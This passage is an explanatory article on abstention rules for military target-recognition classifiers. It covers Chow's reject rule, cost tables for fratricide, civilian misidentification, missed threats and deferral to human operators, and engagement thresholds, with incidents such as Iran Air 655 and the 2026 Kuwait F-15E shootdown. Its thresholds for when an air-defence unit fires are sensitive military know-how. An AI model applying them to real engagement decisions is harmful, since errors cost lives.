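# Assigning costs to fratricide, civilian misidentification, missed threats and delay in military abstention rules

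## Abstention rules and the costs they need

An abstention rule, also called a reject rule, determines when a classifier, a program that sorts objects into categories, gives no answer of its own. Early work on such rules concerned machines that read printed cheques. The same idea now applies in medical screening, genetic testing and military target recognition, where a wrong answer can kill people.

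Suppose an air-defence unit has one unidentified aircraft on its radar. It can engage the aircraft, hold fire, or pass the case to a human operator. Engaging would be a disaster if the aircraft belonged to an ally or carried civilians, as would holding fire if it were about to attack. Passing the case on takes up the operator's attention, and the aircraft keeps flying while the operator thinks.

The best action depends on how probable each identity is and how bad each outcome would be. Sensors and software can supply the probabilities, but people have to assign each outcome a numerical loss on a common scale, because a rule cannot otherwise compare a risk of shooting down a friend with a few seconds of delay. A cost table lists the loss for each combination of action and true identity.

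### Probabilities and expected cost

Suppose a radar sector has seen 1,000 aircraft that nobody could identify at first, and 100 of them turned out to be hostile. Before any further evidence, the next such aircraft has a 0.1 probability of being hostile. This is the prior probability, which depends only on how many hostile and non-hostile aircraft the unit should expect.

Now the unit sends the aircraft an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft normally answer, and gets no reply. Suppose that 80 of the 100 hostile aircraft did not reply, and neither did 45 of the 900 others, because of a faulty transponder or a wrong code. Of the 125 silent aircraft, 80 were hostile, so the probability that a silent aircraft is hostile is 80/125, or 0.64. This is the posterior probability, the probability after the evidence. It is easy to confuse with the proportion of hostile aircraft that stay silent,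 80 per cent, which is the wrong number to act on.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. Here it is 16, because 80 per cent of hostile aircraft are silent when challenged, compared with 5 per cent of the others. A change in the prior changes the posterior but not the likelihood ratio. In a sector with only 20 hostile aircraft per 1,000, the same challenge would leave 16 hostile and 49 non-hostile aircraft silent, and the posterior probability that a silent aircraft is hostile would fall to about 0.25.

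The expected cost of an action is its average cost over many cases that look the same, calculated by multiplying each possible cost by its probability and adding the results. If every error costs 1 and the posterior probability that an aircraft is hostile is 0.64, engaging it has an expected cost of 0.36, since 36 in 100 such aircraft are not hostile. Holding fire has an expected cost of 0.64.

All of this assumes that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. Among aircraft to which it gives a 0.9 probability of being hostile, about 90 in 100 should be hostile.

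### Chow's rule

The standard abstention rule goes back to C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation who was working on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink (Chow, 1957; reprinted in Agrawala, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). Worn print and electrical noise meant that a signal sometimes fitted two characters almost equally well, so Chow let the machine either identify a character or reject the signal. He assigned a weight to every pairing of a decision with a true character, and the machine chose the decision with the lowest expected loss. The weights were "given in advance", not derived mathematically.

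Highleyman (1962) credited Chow with the general solution and set out a simpler case, in which all misreadings cost the same, rejections cost less and correct readings cost nothing. Set the cost of an error at 1 and call the cost of abstaining d. Let p be the highest posterior probability that the system gives to any identity. The rule then follows in three lines:

1. Answering with the most probable identity has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p.
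2. Abstaining costs d, whatever the truth.
3. Answering is cheaper when 1 − p < d, which is the same as p > 1 − d.

The system answers only when its highest posterior probability exceeds 1 minus d. It then names the most probable identity, because all errors cost the same and this choice is the least likely to be wrong.

With two classes, the abstention cost d has to be below one half. Yuan and Wegkamp (2010), in *Classification Methods with Reject Option Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, explain that a system could always toss a fair coin between the two answers, at an average cost of one half, so abstaining is not worthwhile if it costs that much or more. The derivation gives the same limit, because the higher of two posteriors is never below 0.5 and the expected cost of answering is therefore never above 0.5. The limit on d rises with the number of classes. With friend, civilian and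 hostile as separate identities, the highest posterior can be as low as one third, so abstention can be worth using at any d below two thirds.

For the aircraft, suppose that d is 0.1, that the answer "hostile" leads to engaging, and that the answer "not hostile" leads to holding fire. The threshold is 0.9. Four aircraft with different posteriors give these expected costs:

| Probability of being hostile | Engage | Hold fire | Pass to operator | Cheapest action |
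|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.10 | Engage |
| 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.10 | Pass to operator |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Pass to operator |
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.10 | Hold fire |

If the system had to answer every time, its total expected cost over the four aircraft would be 0.68. With the option of passing cases on, the total is 0.27. The entire reduction comes from the two middle cases.

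A d of 0.1 also means that ten abstentions are as bad as one error, which is easy for anyone choosing the number to understand. Someone who would accept twenty abstentions to avoid one error would set d at 0.05, which raises the threshold to 0.95. The system then makes fewer errors but leaves more cases undecided.

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow showed that an optimal system's error rate can be calculated from its reject rates. Each answered case has a probability of error, 1 − p, and the average of these probabilities gives the error rate, so no one has to check the true identities. Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell built on this in a 1972 note, also in Agrawala's collection. They tested a statistical model by comparing the reject rate it predicted with the rate on unlabelled test data. This is appealing for target recognition, where true identities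 are often hard to establish afterwards. But when they estimated the model's parameters from limited data, error estimates based on the reject rate came out too low, so such estimates are unreliable when a system's probabilities are poor.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Poor calibration can make Chow's rule choose the worse option even when the costs are right and the rule is applied correctly. Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of its identifications of 100 aircraft but gets only 80 right. With d at 0.1, it answers all 100 and the errors cost 20, whereas abstaining on all of them would have cost 10.

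How likely this is depends on the classifier. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, warn that posterior probabilities can be hard to estimate with deep neural networks. They observe, however, that Chow's rule doesn't need the exact posterior. If abstaining costs 0.2, the decision depends only on whether the posterior exceeds 0.8, so values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. They therefore train classifiers to find the correct side of the threshold without estimating the probability itself. For the same reason, checks of an existing system can start with calibration close to the thresholds, where it matters most.

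Another remedy is to set a separate rejection threshold for each class. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto proposed this in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), where they showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the posteriors contain estimation errors. Unequal thresholds in a finished system may therefore reflect a decision that one error is worse than another, or they may only correct for bad probabilities. A reviewer can't tell which from the thresholds alone, so the designer should record the costs separately.

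There is also a kind of doubt that Chow's rule doesn't catch at all. The survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, supplies most of the current vocabulary here. It divides an abstaining system into a predictor, which proposes an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to let that answer through. The share of cases that the system answers is its coverage. The survey separates two grounds for rejection:

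- Ambiguity rejection applies where the system cannot reliably tell the classes apart, for example because a fighter and a business jet give similar radar returns at long range.
- Novelty rejection applies where the object is unlike anything in the training data.

Chow's rule handles ambiguity but can miss novelty, because posterior probabilities always add up to one over the identities the classifier knows. If a classifier trained only on fighters and airliners encounters a new type of drone, it must divide its probability between those two identities and may well assign 0.97 to one of them. The rule would then not abstain. Hendrickx and colleagues describe separate checks for novelty, some of which screen each object before it reaches the predictor. They list broken sensors and deliberately misleading inputs among the causes of novelty, and an enemy has every reason to supply misleading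 inputs. No choice of d fixes this weakness in Chow's rule, because the costs act only on probabilities that are already wrong.

### Non-declaration and deferral

The word "abstain" doesn't specify what happens next. Hendrickx and colleagues mark a rejected case with an empty symbol in place of an answer, and passing it to a human expert is one possible next step. Military work needs to distinguish more sharply between the possible next steps.

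In military target recognition, a non-declaration is an output that assigns no identity. An aircraft, for example, stays on the screen as unknown while the radar goes on collecting data, and the system may declare an identity a few seconds later. The "no-call" in genetic testing is similar, and Yuan and Wegkamp mention it as the usual name for the reject option in that field. A deferral gives the case to a human operator, who is expected to decide.

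A non-declaration and a deferral can have very different costs. If the system makes a non-declaration on the earlier aircraft, which had a 0.64 probability of being hostile, and nobody takes the case up, the unit holds fire by default. The expected cost is then that of holding fire, 0.64, not the 0.1 in the table. If a few more seconds of radar data settle the identity, the only cost is that delay. The cost of a deferral is the operator's time plus the cost of any errors the operator makes. A single "cost of abstaining" is undefined unless the designer states which of these will happen.

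Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, likewise describes abstention as the special case of deferral with a single expert and a constant cost. The general problem may involve several experts, each a person or a more powerful model, and the cost of consulting one may vary with the case and its true class. Chow's fixed d is a strong assumption by comparison, because it treats every aircraft as equally easy for the operator to assess and the operator as always equally free to look at it.

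### Why two numbers are not enough

Chow's simple rule uses one cost for all errors and another for abstaining. Military recognition has at least three kinds of error, and nobody would assign them all the same cost. Fratricide is the mistaken engagement of one's own or allied forces. Civilian misidentification is the engagement of civilians or civilian objects because a person or system mistook them for a military target. A missed threat is a hostile object that a unit did not engage because it did not recognise the object in time.

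Suppose, for illustration, that engaging a friend costs 100, missing a hostile aircraft costs 20 and deferring costs 2. To use Chow's simple form, the designer has to divide the cost of deferring by a single error cost to get d, which is 0.02 for fratricide and 0.1 for a missed threat. Either choice misstates the cost of the other error by a factor of five, and an average of the two would misstate both.

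The simple form also counts errors that do no harm. If the system labels an allied fighter as an airliner, the rule assigns the full cost of 1, the same as for labelling the fighter hostile, even though the unit holds fire on both allies and airliners. A cost table for this purpose therefore assigns costs to each combination of action and true identity, rather than to labels.

The theory can accommodate unequal errors, since Chow's general version of 1957 allowed a separate weight for every pairing of true class and decision. He noted that misreading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than misreading it as a nine. The simple form treats all errors as equal for convenience, which makes it easier to state and teach. The general form requires more numbers. Chow suggested that the losses could be measured in dollars or units of utility, and a bank can at least estimate what a misread cheque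 costs it. An air-defence commander has no comparable way to put a number on the loss of a friendly aircraft.

The fixed d is also a problem, because a rule for air defence needs a cost of waiting that changes during the engagement. Passing the case to an operator may do little harm when an unknown aircraft is far away, but when it is close, the same deferral may use up the last chance to fire. If the classifier produces posterior probabilities and a separate rule applies the costs, a new cost requires only a new threshold, which can be set immediately. If the predictor and the rejector were trained together, Hendrickx and colleagues note, changing the reject rate can require complete retraining, which isn't possible during an engagement. The method of Charoenphakdee and colleagues has a related limitation, because the formula they train on includes the cost of abstaining. Keeping the costs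 outside the classifier seems the better choice for a unit whose costs will change, though it brings back the dependence on well-calibrated probabilities that Charoenphakdee and colleagues meant to avoid.

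## Listing the outcomes and what each loss contains

A cost table for air defence needs a column for every identity that affects how bad an action is, and a row for every action the unit can take. The table below has four identities and three actions. Engaging a friend costs 100, missing a hostile aircraft 20 and deferring 2, as before. Each interceptor missile the unit fires costs 1. All four figures are illustrative.

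| Action | Friend | Civilian or neutral | Hostile | Decoy or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | 100 (fratricide) | No figure yet (civilian misidentification) | 0 | 1 (wasted interceptor) |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 20 (missed threat) | 0 |
| Defer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each figure is the loss beyond what the unit would have suffered by taking the best action for that identity. Holding fire is the best action for a friend, an airliner or a flock of birds, so its loss is 0 in those columns. Engaging a hostile aircraft also has a loss of 0, even though it uses up an interceptor, because a unit that knew the aircraft was hostile would have fired anyway. If the wreckage might fall on a town, that cell needs a higher figure.

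The loss of 1 assigned to engaging a decoy has to cover more than the price of the missile. A launcher holds only a few interceptors, and firing one can reveal the launcher's position. An enemy sends decoys to use up interceptors and expose launchers. The figure should also rise as the stock of interceptors runs down. If a unit fires its last interceptor at a decoy and a real attacker is certain to arrive before the unit can reload, the loss is 20, the same as for a missed threat.

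The deferral row has the same figure throughout because it assumes that the operator decides correctly and in time. If that assumption fails, the four cells need different figures, since a delay usually does little harm if the object is a friend but may be fatal if it is hostile.

None of the illustrative figures covers civilians, so someone still has to choose a figure for them. Merging the columns into "hostile" and "not hostile" wouldn't avoid the choice, because it would by default give an airliner the same 100 as a friend.

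A unit acts before it knows the result, so each cell in the table has to be an average of the possible results, weighted by probability. A missile fired at a friendly aircraft may kill the crew, or the crew may eject. If the first outcome is a loss of 150, the second is a loss of 50 and they are equally likely, the cell is 100. A past incident shows only one of the possible outcomes, so anyone who uses past cases to fill in the table also has to consider what else could have happened.

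### Fratricide

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived.

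It is still not publicly settled who fired. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter and no longer thought a ground-launched missile was the most likely cause. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported that specialists who studied images of the incident also blamed an F/A-18 for at least one of the losses, but that public information still did not fully explain the mistake. The 5 October update to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the three aircraft as destroyed by friendly fire and does not identify the shooter. The shooter's identity matters for the cost of deferring because a fighter pilot, unlike a missile battery, can fly closer to look at an aircraft. A former Air Force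 pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot who gets no friendly reply from an aircraft should then identify it by eye.

Equipment is the easiest loss to price. JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says* adjusted a 2019 Air Force figure for inflation and arrived at nearly $40 million per aircraft, or about $120 million in all. Even these figures depend on later decisions. The Congressional Research Service cites an official estimate of $1.9 billion to $3.3 billion for all American equipment losses in the war up to 1 August, a range that reflects different plans for replacing them.

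The incident could easily have killed six crew members, and the loss would then have included the missions they would otherwise have flown. One of the pilots was back in combat about a month later, when a surface-to-air missile hit his jet over Iran, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*. The visible damage to the alliance was also small. Kuwait acknowledged the mistake, and CENTCOM publicly thanked Kuwaiti forces. A table based on this case alone would therefore understate the loss from fratricide.

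*Who Goes There* (1993) covers the less visible losses from fratricide. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technology, wrote the report after friendly fire had caused 24 per cent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. The report lists after-effects such as reluctance to operate in poor visibility or use supporting weapons, loss of confidence in leaders, and too much supervision of units. Its chapter *Avoiding Fratricide* notes that missiles from American aircraft killed nine British soldiers in that war, causing considerable political controversy in the United Kingdom. In its review of past battles, the agency found none whose outcome a fratricidal error had clearly reversed, but some military analysts believed that the psychological effects on surviving troops could outweigh the direct losses.

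Much of the loss from later caution can be quantified because it consists of later missed threats, which already have a figure. If a fratricide makes a unit so hesitant that it misses, on average, one more hostile aircraft, that hesitation accounts for 20 of the 100 assigned to the fratricide.

Fear of fratricide also restricts tactics before anyone has made a mistake. According to *Avoiding Fratricide*, poor identification limited the use of aircraft in close support of ground troops in both world wars. The agency considered the danger of fratricide the main constraint on using fighters and air-defence missiles in the same area. Better identification could allow faster attacks on enemy strong points and closer artillery support. A commander who keeps fighters and missile batteries apart gives up some defence every day, even when no one fires on their own side. This loss comes from poor identification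 in general, so it belongs in the case for buying better equipment. The fratricide cell should include only the extra restrictions that follow from an incident.

The agency also warned against trying to eliminate fratricide. It drew total casualties as a U-shaped curve because, as precautions become stricter, losses to the enemy eventually rise faster than losses to friendly fire fall. It mentioned an allegation that strict identification rules in 1991 had let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down an American jet, although the Defense Department believed that a surface-to-air missile was responsible. The curve is a sketch without data, so it doesn't show where total casualties are lowest, but it does show why a designer can't make the cost of fratricide as large as possible just to be safe.

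### Civilian misidentification

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them while they were fighting Iranian gunboats. The Navy's investigation found from the ship's recorded data that the airliner had been climbing and sending a civilian code.

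The loss from mistakenly shooting down an airliner includes the deaths, the aircraft, possible retaliation, legal claims, damage to the government's standing with other countries, and the effect on the ship's crew and on others who later face the same decision. It also includes harm to the mission, particularly where the force is there to protect civilian traffic.

Compensation is a poor substitute for this account because it can depend on whether the victims earned a wage. In 1996 the United States settled a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. The families received $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not, though hardly anyone would say that killing a child is half as bad as killing a working adult.

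All 290 civilians died, and the attack the crew feared never came close to happening. The crew had reason to fear one, because a year earlier two missiles from an Iraqi aircraft had hit the American frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. This history may make the mistake easier to excuse, but it doesn't reduce the civilian loss. The danger from a real F-14 belongs in the hostile column, where the rule weights it by the probability that the aircraft is hostile. Reducing the civilian figure for the same reason would count the danger twice.

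### Missed threats

In January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding dozens. In *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, Baldor and Madhani (2024) cited two unnamed officials, whose preliminary account was that the drone came in low while an American drone was returning to the base. The defenders may have confused the two, so nobody tried to shoot down the attacking drone. An anonymous early account is weak evidence of what happened, but the situation it describes is a useful test of a cost table.

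In that situation, the friend at risk was a drone with nobody on board. Suppose losing it would cost 3 and the incoming object was equally likely to be friendly or hostile. Engaging would have an expected cost of 1.5, deferring 2 and holding fire 10, so the unit should fire. With the standard cost of 100 for a friend, which is meant to protect pilots, engaging would have an expected cost of 50. The unit would then defer, or hold fire if no operator was free, putting the soldiers on the base at risk to avoid losing a drone.

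The full loss from a missed threat includes the casualties, the damage and whatever the base or unit can no longer do. It can also include escalation by the defender's own side. Baldor and Madhani report that President Biden promised to retaliate for the attack while his administration tried to keep the war between Israel and Hamas from spreading. The loss narrowly avoided was on the same scale as the actual one, since any of the wounded might have died.

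A missed threat can also affect later decisions, usually by making people quicker to fire. *Avoiding Fratricide* describes training exercises in which air-defence gunners who had just come under attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. The Kuwait shootdown came a day after an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba, and Air & Space Forces Magazine described Kuwaiti forces as on edge. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the drone attack contributed to the shootdown. If missed threats do make fratricide more likely, the missed-threat cell should include part of the cost of fratricide, just as the fratricide cell should include some later missed threats.

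Some losses to enemy attack don't belong in the table. According to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Army review of the Port Shuaiba attack found that radar never detected the drone. An abstention rule can act only on objects that the sensors have detected, so no figure in the table could have changed the outcome. Raising the cost of a missed threat after such an attack would make the unit fire more readily at every object it detects, without helping it stop drones that its sensors miss.

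### Why one label hides unlike losses

A table that merges outcomes as "not hostile" has to give the same cost to shooting down an F-15E, which carries two people, and Flight 655, which carried 290. The hostile column has the same problem. Suppose that nine in ten hostile objects are small drones, which cost 5 if missed, and one in ten is a ballistic missile, which costs 155. The average is the familiar 20. Using it for every object overstates the cost of missing a drone by a factor of four and understates the cost of missing a ballistic missile by a factor of almost eight.

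The cost of missing a threat depends on the type of object, what it can reach, and what else could stop it. The drones at Tower 22 and Port Shuaiba killed nine people in total, but either would have done little harm in open desert.

*Avoiding Fratricide* illustrates this with two kinds of air defence. An aircraft carrier is an enormously valuable target that a single attacker can disable if it gets through. During hostilities, Navy fighters therefore presumed that an aircraft approaching the carrier was hostile unless it could prove that it was friendly, or at least not a threat. Fighters defending a large area of Western Europe would have assumed that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until they had positive evidence against it. Shooting down a friend is equally bad in both cases, but letting an enemy pass is much less serious in area defence because there are more layers of fighters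 and missiles behind the first.

Suppose that a hit on a base is 80 units worse than an interception, and that a second layer of defences stops three in four of the aircraft that the first layer lets through. The first layer's missed-threat cost is then one quarter of 80, or 20. If the second layer runs out of missiles, that cost rises to 80, even though neither the aircraft nor the base has changed. The table therefore needs updating when the state of the other defences changes.

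Costs that vary from case to case are normal in other fields. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that checks card payments for fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment, so the cost varies by transaction. The bank always knows this amount, but an air-defence unit may not know how many people are on board an aircraft or where it is heading.

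Separate figures for two types of object are useful when the difference between them could change the decision and the unit can observe it in time. A unit can usually tell a ballistic missile from a small drone by speed and height, so each should have its own column. If the sensors can't distinguish two types, the unit has to use an average of their figures, weighted by each type's probability. A figure may also need to reflect the number of objects at stake. *Avoiding Fratricide* describes a practice informally called "guilt by association", in which a pilot who identifies one aircraft as hostile assumes the same of the others in its formation. One wrong identification can then lead to the loss of several friendly aircraft, so a figure that covers only one is too low.

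### Checking that the table is coherent

Elkan says that in any cost table with two classes and two possible answers, a wrong answer should cost more than the right one for each true class. If this condition fails for one class, the same answer is best whatever the evidence. The failure may be a mistake in the table, but it can also reflect real circumstances. When interceptors are so scarce that using one costs more than the damage a small drone could do, the unit should hold fire even if it is sure that the drone is hostile, so identifying the drone makes no difference to the decision.

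With more than two actions, the rows need to be compared in pairs. If one action costs at least as much as another in every column, the unit never needs to choose the first. In the table above, deferring would fail this test if its cost rose to 20, because holding fire would then cost no more in any column. Even if deferring passes, it may never have the lowest expected cost, which depends on the thresholds that the costs produce.

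Multiplying the whole table by the same positive number changes no decisions. A commander who replaces losses of 100, 20 and 2 with 500, 100 and 10 has only changed the unit, provided that every other cell is also multiplied by five.

Elkan's main warning is about baselines, the starting points from which people measure losses. His example is the cost table for a well-known set of German credit data, which assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. Elkan objects that a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant is, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. Suppose the bank gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 5 from each default. With one customer for each combination of decision and outcome, it loses 4 overall, and with four customers who borrow and repay, it gains 4. These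 results differ by 8, but the table gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

The faulty credit table still leads to the right loan decisions, because adding a constant to one column raises the expected loss of every action by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. The air-defence table was simplified in the same way. Measured from the moment before the decision, its hostile column would be 1 for engaging, 21 for holding and 3 for deferring. Engaging and deferring each use up an interceptor, and the 21 is the full damage from holding fire. Subtracting 1 from each gives 0, 20 and 2, which doesn't affect the choice of action. Adding up losses requires the original column, because with the simplified one a unit that shot down 50 hostile aircraft in a trial would appear to have used no interceptors.

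Mixing baselines within a column changes decisions. Suppose an analyst credits the unit with a gain of 20 for saving the base when it engages a hostile aircraft, and also penalizes it 20 for losing the base when it holds fire. The analyst has measured the gain as if the base were already lost and the penalty as if it were still safe. The difference in value between engaging and holding fire becomes 40 instead of 20, so the unit will fire on weaker evidence than its commander intended. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome from the situation just before the decision.

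The other common fault is to build an error's rarity into its cost. Suppose that one in 100 unidentified objects in a sector is a friend, and an analyst therefore cuts the cost of fratricide from 100 to 1. An aircraft then appears with a posterior probability of 0.6 of being hostile and 0.4 of being friendly. With the correct costs, engaging has an expected cost of 40, holding 12 and deferring 2, so the unit defers. With the reduced figure, engaging has an expected cost of 0.4, so the unit fires. The posterior already reflects how rare friends are, so the analyst has counted their rarity twice.

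A change in how common hostile aircraft are should be reflected in the probabilities. Elkan's formula for this correction amounts to multiplying the odds that an aircraft is hostile by the new prior odds and dividing them by the old ones. A classifier trained on equal numbers of hostile and non-hostile aircraft would give the silent aircraft in the earlier example a probability of 0.94, which the correction lowers to the 0.64 already calculated. Raising the cost of fratricide until the unit stopped firing too readily would instead produce a figure that suited only this sector, and only until the mix of aircraft changed.

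## Turning costs into thresholds for engaging, holding and deferring

With a coherent cost table, an air-defence unit can work out in advance how strong the evidence that an aircraft is hostile must be before it fires, and how weak before it can ignore the aircraft. In the simplest case, an aircraft is either hostile or non-hostile. Let p be the posterior probability that it is hostile, F the cost of engaging a non-hostile aircraft, M the cost of missing a hostile one, and d the cost of deferring to an operator. There is no cost for engaging a hostile aircraft or holding fire on a non-hostile one.

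### The two thresholds

The three actions have these expected costs:

- Engaging costs (1 − p) × F, because the unit pays F only if the aircraft is not hostile.
- Holding fire costs p × M, because the unit pays M only if the aircraft is hostile.
- Deferring costs d in either case.

Engaging has a lower expected cost than deferring when (1 − p) × F is less than d, or p > 1 − d/F. Holding fire has a lower expected cost than deferring when p × M is less than d, or p < d/M. The unit therefore engages when p is above 1 − d/F, holds fire when p is below d/M, and defers when p is in the range between them, called the deferral band.

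With the illustrative costs of 100, 20 and 2, the unit engages when the probability that an aircraft is hostile is above 0.98 and holds when it is below 0.10. An aircraft with a probability of 0.97 now goes to the operator, because engaging it has an expected cost of 3 and deferring costs 2. If both errors cost 1 and deferring costs d, the thresholds become 1 − d and d, which is how Charoenphakdee and colleagues write Chow's original rule for two classes.

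The cost of a missed threat, M, doesn't appear in the engagement threshold. A commander who has just lost a base to a missed drone might double M to 40, expecting the unit to fire sooner. The holding threshold would fall from 0.10 to 0.05, so the unit would defer more cases to the operator. But as long as it can defer at a cost of 2, it would still need a probability above 0.98 to fire.

When no operator is available, the unit has to choose between engaging and holding, and engaging has the lower expected cost when p exceeds F/(F + M). *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (2026) gives the same formula for two-way decisions with unequal error costs. In the running example, this threshold is 100/120, or 0.83, and doubling M lowers it to 0.71. Losing contact with the operator therefore lowers the unit's threshold for engaging from 0.98 to 0.83, even though the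 cost assigned to shooting down a friendly aircraft stays the same.

### When deferring stops being worthwhile

At a probability of 0.83, engaging and holding both have an expected cost of 16.7. This is the worst case for a unit that can't defer, because a higher probability lowers the expected cost of engaging and a lower one lowers the expected cost of holding. Deferring therefore can't reduce the expected cost if it costs 16.7 or more. In general, the limit is FM/(F + M), which also follows from setting the two thresholds equal.

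| Cost of deferring | Hold below | Engage above | Width of deferral band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 16.7 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |

A deferral cost of 17 would pass the pairwise check on the table's rows, since deferring would still cost less than holding fire on a hostile aircraft or engaging a friendly one. But deferring would never have the lowest expected cost.

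Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, derived the same limit but called it the harmonic mean of the two error costs. It is half the harmonic mean, so anyone who calculates the harmonic mean instead of using his formula will get 33.3 here, twice the correct limit, and keep deferring long after it has stopped being worthwhile. In his simulations, the cost of abstaining strongly affected how many cases the classifier left undecided, and he thought this made the method hard to apply where nobody could state that cost.

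Each extra unit of deferral cost raises the holding threshold by 0.05 and lowers the engagement threshold by only 0.01. If this cost rises equally for every aircraft, the deferral band narrows, and most of the part it loses becomes holding fire. This may surprise a designer who expects a hurried unit to shoot more.

The result is different if delay is expensive only when the aircraft is hostile. Let deferring cost dN for a non-hostile aircraft and dH for a hostile one. The rule is easiest to state in odds, p/(1 − p):

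- Engage when the odds exceed (F − dN)/dH.
- Hold when the odds are below dN/(M − dH).
- Defer in between, provided that dN/F + dH/M is less than 1.

If dN stays at 2 and dH rises to 5, the engagement threshold falls from 0.98 to about 0.95, while the holding threshold rises only from 0.10 to about 0.12. The unit then defers less, mostly because it fires in cases it would have deferred before.

Separate deferral costs for hostile and non-hostile aircraft also make it impossible to recover the cost table from the thresholds. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, showed that the cost terms of an abstaining classifier are partly redundant, so there is no single consistent way to interpret them. For example, suppose that engaging a non-hostile aircraft costs 99, missing a hostile one costs 11, and deferring costs 1 for a non-hostile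 aircraft and 2 for a hostile one. The unit should then engage when the probability that the aircraft is hostile is above 0.98, hold when it is below 0.10, and defer in between. A table with costs of 100 for engaging a non-hostile aircraft, 20 for missing a hostile one and 2 for any deferral gives exactly the same thresholds. But if the operator is unavailable and the unit cannot defer, it should fire above 0.90 under the first table and above 0.83 under the second.

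### Adding civilians

So far F has covered every non-hostile aircraft. Suppose now that engaging a civilian aircraft costs 200, twice as much as engaging a friendly one. This figure, like the others, is illustrative. Holding fire on a civilian aircraft costs nothing, and deferring still costs 2.

An aircraft has a 0.985 probability of being hostile. If the only other possibility is that it is a friend, engaging has an expected cost of 0.015 × 100, or 1.5, and the unit should fire. If the only other possibility is that it is a civilian aircraft, the expected cost is 0.015 × 200, or 3, and the unit should defer.

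| Hostile | Friend | Civilian | Engage | Hold | Defer | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.985 | 0.015 | 0 | 1.5 | 19.7 | 2 | Engage |
| 0.985 | 0 | 0.015 | 3.0 | 19.7 | 2 | Defer |
| 0.985 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 1.8 | 19.7 | 2 | Engage |
| 0.981 | 0.019 | 0 | 1.9 | 19.6 | 2 | Engage |

The unit should fire on the aircraft in the last row, which might be a friend, but not on the one in the second row, which is more likely to be hostile but might be an airliner. No single confidence threshold on "hostile" can produce both decisions, because it would have to be below 0.981 to allow fire on the possible friend and at least 0.985 to prevent fire on the possible airliner.

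The correct test adds the expected costs of engaging a friend and engaging a civilian. If f is the probability of a friend and c the probability of a civilian, engaging has a lower expected cost than deferring when 100f + 200c is less than 2. The holding threshold stays at 0.10 because holding fire has zero cost whether the target is a friend or a civilian, so the split between them makes no difference. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) sets out the same comparison of expected costs for any number of identities and actions.

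Some classifiers report only the probability that an object is hostile, so a unit using one must rely on a single threshold. A threshold of 0.99 is the cautious choice, because engaging above it has an expected cost of at most 2, even if all the remaining probability is civilian. The unit will then sometimes defer when it should have fired, at an extra expected cost of up to 1 per aircraft. With a threshold of 0.98, it will sometimes fire when it should have deferred, at an extra expected cost of up to 2. These amounts are small for one aircraft but add up where civil and military traffic mix, and the extra cost at 0.98 comes entirely from added risk to civilians.

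### The likelihood-ratio form

A designer can also state the thresholds as likelihood ratios, which keeps the performance of the sensors separate from the costs and the expected mix of aircraft. The posterior odds that an aircraft is hostile equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the rule for two identities with a single deferral cost becomes:

- Engage when the likelihood ratio exceeds (prior probability of non-hostile / prior probability of hostile) × (F − d)/d.
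- Hold when it is below (prior probability of non-hostile / prior probability of hostile) × d/(M − d).

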